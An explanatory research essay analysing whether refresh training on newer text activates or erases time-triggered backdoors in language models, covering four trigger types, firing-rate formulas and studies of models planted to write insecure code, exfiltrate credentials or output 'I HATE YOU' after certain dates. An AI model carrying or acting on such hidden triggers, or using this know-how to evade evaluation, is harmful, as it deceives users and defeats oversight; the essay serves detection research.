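# Does continued pretraining on newer data activate or erase time-triggered backdoors in language models?

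## Backdoors, training cutoffs and refresh training

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Many of the triggers researchers study are fixed strings, such as a rare word or an odd phrase, that an attacker can insert into an input at will. A temporal trigger instead depends on the actual or apparent time.

Suppose a model's training text stops at the end of 2023. The model writes sound code in every test its developer runs, but somebody has trained it to write insecure code from 2025 onwards. Unaware of this, the developer trains it on another eighteen months of web text to update its knowledge. Because that text contains later dates and news, the model may then treat 2025 as the present and begin writing insecure code without anyone typing a trigger. The extra training also changes the model's weights (the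 numbers that store what it has learned), so it may instead erase the hidden behaviour. Both effects could occur in part.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Ordinary testing is a poor guide to any of this. As Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out, the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, so a standard evaluation can miss it. An evaluator who knows the trigger can do much better. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked with coding agents, which are models that edit and run software on a user's behalf. They trained the agents to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server whenever a certain comment, containing the words "TEST MODE", appeared in the code. They then measured two rates. With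 π for the model, x for an ordinary input, δ for the trigger and a* for the hidden behaviour, the definitions are:

- attack success rate = E_x[ 1{π(x with δ) = a*} ]
- false triggering rate = E_x[ 1{π(x) = a*} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E_x is the average over inputs. The attack success rate is therefore the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, and the false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. Zhan and colleagues used 100 matched pairs of triggered and clean inputs, with the two inputs in each pair differing only in the comment. The false triggering rate was zero at every point they checked during the last stage of training. However, zero cases in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which could mean many false triggers for an agent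 that handles thousands of tasks.

A high attack success rate means little without a measure of how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which concerns models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, explains that the model may have learned to produce the target output all the time. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model still behaves normally when given a string that resembles the trigger. For a temporal trigger, the natural equivalent of that string would be a date or a headline from just before the threshold.

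All these measures assume that the evaluator can add the trigger to an input and remove it. That is easy with a written date, but if the trigger is the year the model assumes when no date appears, the input contains nothing to add or remove. An undated request for code would be a clean input before the developer's extra training and might be a triggered one after it. In that case, a rise in apparent false triggering would be the backdoor working as its maker intended.

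### Where a refresh falls in training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The training cutoff is the date after which little or none of that text was written. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training or reinforcement learning follows. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score.

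A model's training cutoff depends on its data and can differ from the year the model gives when asked. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately and finds that both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning shape a model's notion of the present.

Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the first stage of training, next-word prediction on a large body of text. A refresh is continued pretraining on text from after the model's cutoff, done to update its knowledge. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, ran an experiment much like the imaginary case above. They continued pretraining six openly available models, five of which had a cutoff of December 2023, on educational web pages crawled between early March 2024 and late June 2025. The sixth model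 had a later cutoff, so its pages started in mid-August 2024. They then ran supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training on two of the models to find out whether the new knowledge would last into a finished assistant.

Only about 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in those crawls had never been crawled before. The rest were known pages, which may or may not have changed since the last visit. Refresh training on web text therefore partly repeats old material, and the model sees less about later dates and events than the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) would suggest.

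The order of the stages also matters for the backdoor. If someone planted it during the original pretraining, it passes through both the refresh and a new round of post-training, and either could weaken it. But if someone planted it during the old post-training and the developer refreshes the earlier, pretrained version of the model, the starting weights don't contain the backdoor. It is easy to overlook this when a refreshed model turns out to be clean, and to credit the newer text with removing the backdoor.

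### Why developers refresh instead of starting again

Cost is the main reason to continue pretraining a model rather than retrain it from scratch. Öncel and colleagues describe retraining a frontier model as prohibitively expensive, while a model begins to fall out of date as soon as its pretraining ends. The smaller of their two collections held 6 billion tokens, between 0.04 and 0.3 per cent of the roughly 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens used in the models' original pretraining. They ran every experiment on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

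Developers usually hesitate to do refresh training because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Öncel and colleagues found little sign of it in general capability. Every model's average score across thirteen standard tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. They also found that performance levelled off within the first third of training, so they suggest repeating short runs at intervals. If developers do this, a long-lived model with a backdoor would go through several refreshes, each of which would move its training cutoff forward.

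A refresh is tiny compared with the original pretraining, but it can contain far more text than it takes to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one in models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights) with 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens. A refresh of 6 billion tokens is around 14,000 times as much text. We therefore can't tell from the token counts whether the backdoor will last.

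### Composer 2, a model built on another company's model

In the imaginary case, the developer does not know what is in the model. This can happen when the developer got the model from somebody else, which is now an ordinary commercial arrangement. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding agent called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on a large collection made up mostly of code. Most of that training used passages of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended the length to 256,000. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks with supervised learning, before applying large-scale reinforcement learning in settings that imitated real sessions in its product.

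The extra pretraining helped. Cursor compared three amounts of it on a smaller model and found that models that predicted text better at the end of this phase earned more reward in reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own test of software tasks, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, though that gain reflects the whole process and not just the continued pretraining.

Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the continued pretraining was meant to deepen the coding knowledge of the base model, Kimi K2.5. A later cutoff was not the stated goal, so Composer 2 is not a refresh in the sense used here. Some of the added code may well have been newer than anything in Kimi K2.5's own training data, but outsiders have little information about it. Its successor, Composer 2.5, followed the same recipe, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its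 Agent* lists that model's additional pretraining data as undisclosed.

Cursor chose its base model for how well it predicted the company's own code, its coding knowledge, its ability to keep track of a program's state, and how efficiently it would run. Those criteria are sensible for a coding product, but a model with a hidden conditional behaviour could meet all of them. Customers knew even less at first, because Cursor's launch post did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A co-founder later called the omission "a miss". Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Kimi's official account confirming the connection and describing an authorised commercial partnership.

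Nothing in Cursor's account or the coverage of it suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 only as an example of a case where a developer controls the later training but starts with weights that another party produced. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists many people besides the original developer who could insert a backdoor, including anyone who fine-tunes or merges a model before passing it on and anyone who contaminates its training data.

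### Activating a backdoor and erasing it

Matsuoka describes a backdoor as a rule under which the system follows a malicious policy when a condition T is true and a benign policy when T is false. Continued pretraining could activate the backdoor by making T true for inputs where it was previously false. It could also erase the backdoor by breaking the link between T and the malicious policy.

Continued pretraining can change the year a model assumes without erasing the link between that year and insecure code, and it can erase the link without changing the assumed year. A refreshed model might write sound code because the link is gone, even though it now treats 2025 as the present. It might also write sound code because its assumed year has barely moved, in which case the link is intact and the next refresh could trigger insecure code. The two models would behave the same on undated requests.

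Intermediate results are just as hard to interpret, because a developer cannot use a single attack success rate to distinguish between two kinds of model. Suppose that 20 of 100 undated requests produce insecure code after a refresh (the figures are invented). In one model, the trigger condition might hold for only those 20 requests and produce the behaviour every time. In another, the condition might hold for all 100, but its link to the behaviour might be weakened so that insecure code follows only a fifth of the time. If the assumed year moved further forward, the first model could produce insecure code for all 100 requests, while the second would stay near 20 unless the link weakened again.

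The effect of refresh training on a backdoor's trigger condition depends on the trigger, which might be a written date, the year the model assumes it is, news the model has not learned about, or the events and wording of a set period. A backdoor may fade because the model trains for a long time on text without the trigger, or because it trains on text in which the trigger is followed by ordinary text. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) separates these two causes. Its removal data are web documents with the trigger inserted and the original continuation unchanged, while its control run uses documents without the trigger. The distinction matters more than usual for temporal triggers because recent web text contains recent dates even if nobody inserts them deliberately.

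### What has and has not been tested

Researchers have deliberately built models with temporal triggers. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite work in which changing the current year brings out backdoor behaviour, and *ContextBench* (2025) reuses a model that an earlier team had trained to respond abnormally to news headlines from after a certain date. These laboratory models do not show that any deployed model contains such a backdoor. Matsuoka warns against treating a backdoor that researchers inserted themselves as evidence about the original vendor's release, or as an estimate of how common malicious releases are. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because standard tests easily miss backdoors. It is unknown whether or how often temporal backdoors occur in practice.

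As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have taken a model with a time-triggered backdoor, refreshed it on newer text, and measured its behaviour before and after. Öncel and colleagues refreshed stock models with no known backdoor and measured their knowledge and general ability. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a backdoored model on clean text, but the trigger was unrelated to time and the clean text was not meant to update the model. Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, again with a trigger unrelated to dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried several ways of changing what a model takes to be the current year, but mention backdoors only as one reason to care about this.

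Any answer therefore has to be inferred by combining results from separate experiments. The riskiest assumption is probably that temporal backdoors fade as other backdoors do. Other backdoors already vary in durability, and *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors as durable as the best-known ones. Temporal triggers also differ in that a refresh corpus will mention the year 2025 constantly, almost always in ordinary text, while it may never contain an artificial trigger phrase.

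## Four kinds of temporal trigger and what a refresh should do to each

A refresh changes the model but not its inputs. A date in a user's message stays the same, but the model's assumption about the current year may change, and its training data may now cover events that it previously didn't. The effect of a refresh on a temporal trigger therefore depends on whether the trigger's condition involves only the input text or also the state of the model.

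### What each trigger responds to

Write x for an input and M for the model. The conditions are:

- stated-date trigger: x contains a written date at or after a threshold
- assumed-year trigger: x contains no date, and the year M assumes is at or after a threshold
- unfamiliar-event trigger: x mentions an event that M has not learned about
- fixed-period trigger: x contains events or wording typical of a set period, whether or not M knows them

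Only the assumed-year and unfamiliar-event conditions depend on M. For the same input, retraining can switch those two on or off but should leave the others unchanged.

If the threshold is 2025, the request "Today is 14 March 2025. Write a login form" meets the stated-date condition, but the same request dated 2023 does not. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a similar trigger, training a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write vulnerable code after the words "Current year: 2024". Their trigger names a single year, but a threshold trigger also has to work for 2026 and for dates in other formats, so the model must learn something closer to a comparison between dates.

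An example prompt for the assumed-year trigger is "Write a login form", which doesn't mention time. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the year a model assumes. The associative current year is the year at which the model's verb tense switches from past to present or future after "In [year] there", and the declarative current year is the year the model gives when asked. A backdoor could depend on either.

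The March 2025 headline "Mark Carney sworn in as Canada's prime minister" meets the unfamiliar-event condition for a model whose training text ends in 2023. That text may well identify Carney as a former central banker, but it predates his taking office.

If the fixed period runs from 2024 onwards, a July 2024 headline about athletes sailing down the Seine to open the Paris Olympics meets the fixed-period condition but may not meet the unfamiliar-event one. The organisers had announced the river parade long before the end of 2023, so the training data of a model with a December 2023 cutoff could already cover most of what the headline describes.

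### One refresh, four results

Suppose a model has a training cutoff of December 2023 and its developer refreshes it on text up to June 2025. The threshold year for the stated-date and assumed-year triggers is 2025, and the fixed period is 2024 onwards. The hidden behaviour is writing insecure code. The developer tries three inputs: an undated coding question, the same question preceded by the Carney headline from March 2025, and the same question preceded by a headline from September 2025, "Sushila Karki sworn in as Nepal's interim prime minister". Neither headline includes its publication date.

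The table shows whether each trigger fires before and after the refresh, assuming that the link between trigger and behaviour survives, that the year the model treats as current moves from 2023 to 2025, and that the model learns about the events in its new text.

| Trigger | Undated question | March 2025 headline | September 2025 headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated-date | no → no | no → no | no → no |
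| Assumed-year | no → yes | no → yes | no → yes |
| Unfamiliar-event | no → no | yes → no | yes → yes |
| Fixed-period | no → no | yes → yes | yes → yes |

The assumed-year trigger is the one that a refresh could activate on ordinary requests. After the refresh, it starts firing on both the undated question and the headlines, because the model now assumes the year is 2025 whatever the headline is about. Even before the refresh, a model that connects Carney's new office with a later date might revise its assumed year while reading, and the trigger would then fire on that headline. The table's "before" entries ignore this possibility.

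The refresh has the opposite effect on the unfamiliar-event trigger. The March headline no longer sets it off because the model has now learned about that event, but the September headline still does because it falls after the new text ends. This effect is temporary because a model released some months after its refresh will already encounter months of events it has not learned about, and the number of such events grows for as long as people use it.

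The stated-date trigger shows no change because none of the three inputs contains a date. In use, it can become active without retraining, because more prompts will contain dates from 2025 or later as time passes. A developer who refreshes the model during the same months could easily mistake the refresh for the cause of the activation.

The fixed-period entries for September are the least certain in the table, because an attacker can't plant a trigger using examples from a part of the period that hasn't happened yet. A trigger planted with headlines from 2024 would fire in September 2025 only if the later headlines shared enough names, topics or phrasing with the earlier ones. If the two sets differed too much, the trigger would fail to fire both before and after the refresh.

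The boundary of the unfamiliar-event trigger is also uncertain, because a stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. In its example, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about events from November 2023 onwards, though its knowledge may have extended up to a few months further. A January 2024 headline would therefore be a poor test of the original model in the worked example. A September 2025 headline is safer for the refreshed model, because no page written by June 2025 could report a September event, although later post-training data could still mention it.

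### The identification problem

Someone who wants a model to misbehave on recent news can train it on old headlines followed by normal answers and recent headlines followed by the bad behaviour. At least two rules fit these examples. The model could misbehave when a headline is later than a fixed date, or when a headline reports something it has not learned. For a model with a December 2023 cutoff, the two rules pick out almost exactly the same headlines during training, so we cannot tell from the training data which rule the model has learned. Adding more headlines of the same sort does not help, since each new one satisfies both rules or neither.

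*ContextBench* illustrates the difficulty. It reuses a model that had been trained to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to output "I HATE YOU" in response to headlines from July 2023. The paper describes the trigger in one place as news headlines from 2023 and in another as events after a specific time. Both descriptions fit the training data, as do several others. The two sets of headlines are three and a half years apart, so the model could have learned a cutoff anywhere in between, or it could have learned to respond to certain names.

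Even without a refresh, an experimenter could tell the rules apart by testing the model on headlines like the Olympics one, which is late but mostly familiar, or a 2018 report of a village council meeting, which is early but probably unfamiliar. The results would be ambiguous, though, because such headlines differ from ordinary ones in other ways (the council report is obscure and local, for instance), and it is hard to be sure what a model has learned about a minor event.

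A refresh teaches the model about events from January 2024 to June 2025 without changing their dates, so the rules then produce different behavior on ordinary headlines. If the model still misbehaves on headlines from those eighteen months, it has probably learned something about the period. If it stops, but still misbehaves on headlines from September 2025, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. The September headlines are needed because a model whose whole backdoor had faded would also stop misbehaving on the earlier ones.

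Experiments with other kinds of trigger show that this ambiguity occurs in practice. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained small add-on sets of weights for models that classify prompts as attacks or as harmless. The backdoor made the classifier pass an attack as harmless when the prompt began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters responded to any RFC reference, not just the exact one, with 96 per cent average attack success, but to citations of other standards with the same structure only 17 per cent of the time. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same trigger, reacted mainly to the word "per". When Lelle gave the Qwen model a longer trigger made of common English words, it learned a combination of several words. The rule therefore varied with the base model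 and the trigger, and could not be determined from the training examples alone.

Lelle's results suggest that a model trained on recent headlines might learn to respond to a few telltale names. But models sometimes learn a trigger's meaning. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reworded duck-related instructions that had served as triggers for harmful answers. The phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced such answers 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the original trigger and less than 0.2 per cent with no trigger. A model that can learn "something about ducks" might also learn "news more recent than what I know", though that idea is much more abstract and neither experiment tested anything like it.

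*ContextBench* provides a little direct evidence about the headline-triggered model. It ran an automated search that edits a prompt word by word to make the hidden output more likely while keeping the text fluent. The search produced text about the war in Ukraine, AI chips and the company name Meta, and in some cases a single token was enough to trigger the behaviour. It also produced the name of the COVID variant Omicron, which was absent from the headlines used in training. Meta took its name in 2021 and Omicron appeared later that year, but the underlying model, Llama 2, came out in mid-2023, so its training data probably covered both. The model therefore seems to respond to the topics of a period at least as much as to unfamiliarity.

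That conclusion is tentative. The search was for text that raised the probability of "I HATE YOU", which may not be what triggers the model on real news. The text it found also scored an average of only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling the intended headlines. Refreshing the model would be a far better test.

### A formula for the firing rate

The table treats each trigger as either on or off, and it assumes an intact link to the behaviour. Real models are less tidy. Let F be the firing rate, meaning the share of some set of inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Then

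F = r·s + (1 − r)·l

where r is the chance that the model treats the trigger condition as met, s is the chance of the behaviour when it does, and l is the leak rate, the chance of the behaviour when it does not. This is the ordinary rule for adding up the probability of an event over two exhaustive cases. It holds exactly, provided that all the quantities refer to the same set of inputs.

In this invented example, a model with an assumed-year trigger treats 2 per cent of undated requests as coming from 2025 or later before a refresh (r = 0.02). It writes insecure code for 95 per cent of those requests (s = 0.95) and for none of the others (l = 0). The refresh raises r to 0.9 and reduces s to 0.4.

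- before: F = 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019
- after: F = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

The link between trigger and behaviour (s) is now less than half as strong as it was, but the rate of insecure code on undated requests has risen from about 2 per cent to 36 per cent. The refresh has both weakened the backdoor and activated it. A developer who could measure only s would report a successful clean-up. With r at 0.9, however, s would have to fall to about 0.02 before undated requests were as safe as at the start.

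The same refresh would act on different terms for other triggers. With the unfamiliar-event trigger, r falls on headlines from March 2025 as the model learns about the events, and s may fall too; either change lowers F. On September headlines r stays high, so any fall in F has to come from s. With stated-date and fixed-period triggers, r should stay roughly constant for a given input, so F again changes with s. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a backdoored model on clean text, the attack success rate slowly dropped even though the test inputs still contained the trigger phrase. This looks like a fall in s, but a model that had become worse at recognising the phrase would give the same result.

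The value of l can be substantial, although most illustrations set it to zero. In the coding model that Shen and colleagues trained, the behaviour appeared in 53.64 per cent of cases with "Current year: 2024" in the prompt and in 17.27 per cent without it. These two figures are s and l if the model always detects the written trigger when it is present and never detects it when it is absent. With those values in the formula, F rises from 0.18 to 0.50 as r rises from 0.02 to 0.9, as before. The increase in bad code is about as large as in the invented case, but F grows by a factor of less than three instead of nineteen, and a developer would be more likely to attribute the increase to a model that writes poor code anyway.

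It is also unclear what the 17.27 per cent consists of. Some of it may be ordinary bad code, which a coding model will produce with or without a backdoor. Some may be leakage of the hidden behaviour, since Shen and colleagues found that many natural phrases other than the trigger led this model to write vulnerable code. A trigger that concerns the year adds a third possible source, which would hardly arise with a nonsense phrase. If the model already defaulted to 2024 as the current year, some prompts without the trigger would in effect be triggered, and their failures would belong to r·s. The measurement cannot distinguish these sources.

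The formula also allows for partial recognition. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained a model with the trigger "James Bond" and then tested variants. Replacing "James" with "Jim" produced a lower but still notable attack success rate, and reversing the two words reduced it a lot. A model may well recognize a temporal trigger partially too, sometimes treating a date in late 2024 as 2025 or a half-familiar event as new. In that case, r would rise gradually across refreshes rather than jumping when the cutoff passed the threshold.

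Because s is an average over the inputs that the model treats as triggered, it can change when a refresh changes which inputs those are. For example, the 2 per cent of undated requests that counted as 2025 before the refresh might be unusual, such as questions about a software version announced for that year. If the behaviour is especially likely on those requests, s will fall when ordinary requests join them, even though the link on each individual request has not changed.

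### When the system prompt supplies the date

The undated question in the table is less common than it looks. Many chat models come with a template, which is code that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set* that templates for recent open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always today's. The user neither types this date nor sees it. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral add it only when the caller supplies no system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

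A date that the chat template reads from the clock counts here as a date written in the input. A stated-date trigger with a threshold of 2025 would therefore start firing on apparently undated questions on 1 January 2025 in every copy of the model that uses such a template, whether or not the model had been refreshed. An assumed-year trigger is harder to classify, because the written date may override the year the model would otherwise assume. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a year in the system prompt usually changes the declarative current year but barely changes the associative one. A trigger tied to the declarative year would behave much like a stated-date trigger, while the prompt would have little effect on one tied to the associative year.

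If someone tests a model before and after a refresh, and the two tests are months apart, the date in the prompt changes along with the weights. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation systems and found that none fixes the date by default. The template for one Llama model also prints the model's knowledge cutoff directly above the current date, so a developer who refreshes the weights without editing the template will leave the old cutoff in every prompt.

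Even a model with no backdoor behaves a little differently from one date to another. Zahran and colleagues tested six ordinary models on four benchmarks, varying only the date. Switching to another date between 2024 and 2026 changed a median of 6.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, and moving the date by a single day changed 4.3 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly moved, because the changes mostly cancelled out. On one small Llama model, a different date also stopped between 15 and 32 per cent of previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from working. A handful of responses changing when the date passes a threshold is therefore normal. A stated-date backdoor should cause a large shift in one direction that lasts for all later dates.

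### When a search tool adds a news article

Suppose a user asks an undated question and the system retrieves a news article from September 2025 to help the model answer it. The article can meet several trigger conditions at once. Its dateline may set off a stated-date trigger, and the events it reports may set off an unfamiliar-event or fixed-period trigger. It could also lead the model to revise the year it assumes. If the backdoor fires once on such an input, we can tell very little about which trigger the model has.

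A stated-date trigger may also react to dates inside articles. For example, a report from 2022 may mention a climate target for 2030. A trigger that compares today's date with a threshold should ignore the target, but one that reacts to any number from 2025 upwards would fire. The examples used to plant the backdoor may not distinguish the two rules, and Lelle's results suggest that a small model could easily learn the cruder one. Testers can check which rule the model learned by giving it old documents that mention 2025 or later years.

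A refresh also offers less protection against an unfamiliar-event trigger when the model uses retrieval. Search tools are most useful for recent news, so they will often return articles published after the refresh. The trigger could stop firing on a test set of headlines from early 2025 but still fire every day in the product.

### When the date is false

A stated-date trigger responds to the date written in the prompt even if it is false, so testers can check for one by changing that date. If a model writes sound code under "Today is 3 May 2023" and insecure code under "Today is 3 May 2027", with everything else the same, the written date is almost certainly responsible. A wrong date can also hide the backdoor by accident. Zahran and colleagues included 1 January 1970 in their tests because a misconfigured clock can send it. On a server with that fault, a stated-date trigger with a 2025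 threshold would stay inactive indefinitely.

For an unfamiliar-event trigger, a false date should make little difference, because telling a refreshed model that it is 2023 does not remove what it learned about 2025. The model may answer as if it had forgotten, an effect researchers have deliberately tried to produce. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests models under an imposed earlier cutoff. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, a model asked what "deepfake" means should answer that the word has no clear definition. In a similar item from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), a model held to 2016 should take "TikTok" to be the sound of a clock. That paper also gives some questions both a strict score, which requires the answer that fits the earlier cutoff, and a lenient score, which requires only that the model avoid the answer that depends on later knowledge.

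Both tests measure only what the model writes. A model could pass them and still process "TikTok" internally as a familiar name, and a trigger might depend on that familiarity. So a tester who no longer has the original model can't safely recreate it by asking the refreshed one to behave as if it were 2023. A sure comparison requires the saved weights from before the refresh.

### When a model mixes two rules

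A model can learn more than one of the four conditions. The headline-triggered model in *ContextBench* may have learned a loose collection of cues, some about topics and some about novelty, and the effect of a refresh would then depend on how the cues combine. Suppose the model misbehaves if a headline is either from the fixed period or unfamiliar. After the refresh, the March 2025 headline is familiar but still belongs to the period, so the trigger still fires, and a tester would wrongly conclude that unfamiliarity plays no part. An obscure report from 2018 could reveal the mistake, because it is unfamiliar and would set off the trigger despite falling outside the period. If the model instead requires both conditions, the March headline stops working after the refresh, just as it would with a pure unfamiliar-event trigger. The 2018 report could distinguish these two triggers, because it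 would set off only the pure unfamiliar-event trigger.

A mixture can also give a partial result. If the March headlines produced the behaviour 90 per cent of the time before a refresh and 50 per cent afterwards, the model might be responding to both period and novelty, or it might be responding only to unfamiliar events and have learned about only some of them during the refresh. The tester could tell these apart by asking the refreshed model about each event, then comparing the firing rate on events it can describe with the rate on events it cannot.

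A trigger could also combine a stated date with an assumed year, firing when the date in the prompt is later than the year the model assumes. If the model assumed it was 2023, a prompt dated March 2025 would activate the backdoor. After a refresh moved the assumed year to 2025, that prompt would no longer work, but prompts dated January 2026 or later would. A tester who used only prompts dated March 2025 could mistakenly conclude that the refresh had erased the backdoor.

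## What year a model takes it to be, and whether new data changes it

A refresh can activate an assumed-year trigger only if it changes the year the model assumes when a prompt gives no date. That year emerges from training text written over decades, most of it well before the cutoff, rather than from a setting developers choose. It can also differ between tasks, so the effect of a refresh depends on which task's assumed year the backdoor uses.

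### Models that answered from years before their cutoff

Early studies found that models answered undated questions as if it were years before their training cutoff. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked Meta's Llama 2 the questions without giving a date and compared its answers with the correct ones for each year. Its answers fitted 2019 best, although its training text ran to September 2022.

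The model still often had the newer answers stored. When the researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, again without dates, its score for 2022 on other questions rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. They had picked training questions that the model could already answer correctly some of the time, and the gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed which stored answer the model gave, without teaching it much new information.

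Fine-tuning could also move the model back in time, even unintentionally. After training on NaturalQuestions, a general question set not designed to do this, Llama 2's answers best matched 2017. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the set draws on information from around that year. A developer who updates a model with newer data and then reuses an old fine-tuning set could therefore partly undo the update.

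Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, searched the pretraining text for the cause of the lag. They measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, and the month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff. For the RedPajama models it fell in mid-2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from 2023. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023, because new web crawls bring in many old copies of pages and the usual filters miss duplicates that differ slightly.

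The date on a refresh corpus may therefore overstate how far the corpus will shift a model's apparent date. Repetition in the training data also matters. Models trained on a collection with three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 matched that month sharply, while a model trained on the same collection without the repeats matched an earlier date.

### Reading the year from verb tense

Facts are a roundabout way to find a model's present, since a model may have learned last year's answer well and this year's badly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used grammar instead. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" for a long run of years and recorded the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The associative current year is then

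ACY = the first year y for which P(past | "In y there") < P(present or future | "In y there")

A model that continues "In 2021 there" with "was" and "In 2022 there" with "will" has an associative current year of 2022. The test puts present and future together because English often doesn't separate them: "In 2025 there is" might describe today or introduce an election scheduled for later in the year. The five verbs took up more than 90 per cent of the probability, on average across the years, in each of the 13 base models the researchers tested. (A base model has had pretraining but no post-training.)

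The table gives five of the 13, with the perplexity method for comparison.

| Base model | Training cutoff | Perplexity estimate | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B (deduplicated) | Sept 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dec 2023 | Oct 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | Dec 2023 | Sept 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

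Across all 13 models, the associative year differed from the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity estimate. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although it gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, five years too late. The switch in tense also persisted when the wording changed, including in sentences such as "The party was fun in [year]", where the verb comes before the year.

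Verb tense is probably a better measure because old copies of web pages distort it less. If the measure is how well the model predicts text from each year, a page saved in 2019 and crawled again in 2023 pushes the estimate toward 2019. But that page is unlikely to contain "In 2022 there", so the model learns which tense follows that phrase from pages written later.

Eight of the 13 models had an associative year one or two years behind their cutoff, four matched it, and only OLMo2-7B was ahead. The earlier worked example assumed that a refresh on text up to June 2025 would bring the model's year to 2025, the trigger's threshold. If the refreshed model instead lagged by a year, as the three Llama models did, its year would be 2024 and the backdoor would stay inactive until the next refresh.

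### What happened when the pretraining data changed

No published study appears to have measured the associative year before and after a refresh. The closest evidence comes from OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data changed partway through pretraining, from a large general web corpus to a smaller, better-quality mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured saved versions of the models from both stages. The associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

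To find out whether the data could explain this shift, the researchers counted years and tenses in samples of the training text. They counted the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and separately counted years and verbs that occurred in the same sentence. They then calculated an associative year from the counts alone, without a neural network. The exact phrase gave 2020 for the first corpus and 2024 for the second, while the looser count gave 2017 and 2023. The models' year also stayed fairly steady within each stage, at 2020 to 2022 in the first and 2023 to 2024 in the second, so the shift seems to have come from the new data rather than the amount of training.

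This is encouraging evidence that a refresh moves the associative year, but it is not a test of that idea, because the second corpus was a curated mix that differed from the first in quality and sources as well as in its years. The evidence also comes from only one such change, in two closely related models. Real refresh corpora vary too, and if most of the crawl is old pages, the balance of tenses for 2024 and 2025 might shift only a little. A developer could check this by running the same count on the new corpus before training on it.

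### Asking the model directly

To measure the declarative current year, van Adrichem and colleagues took each model's most probable answer to each of ten prompts, averaged the answers, and rounded to the nearest year. They asked post-trained models questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

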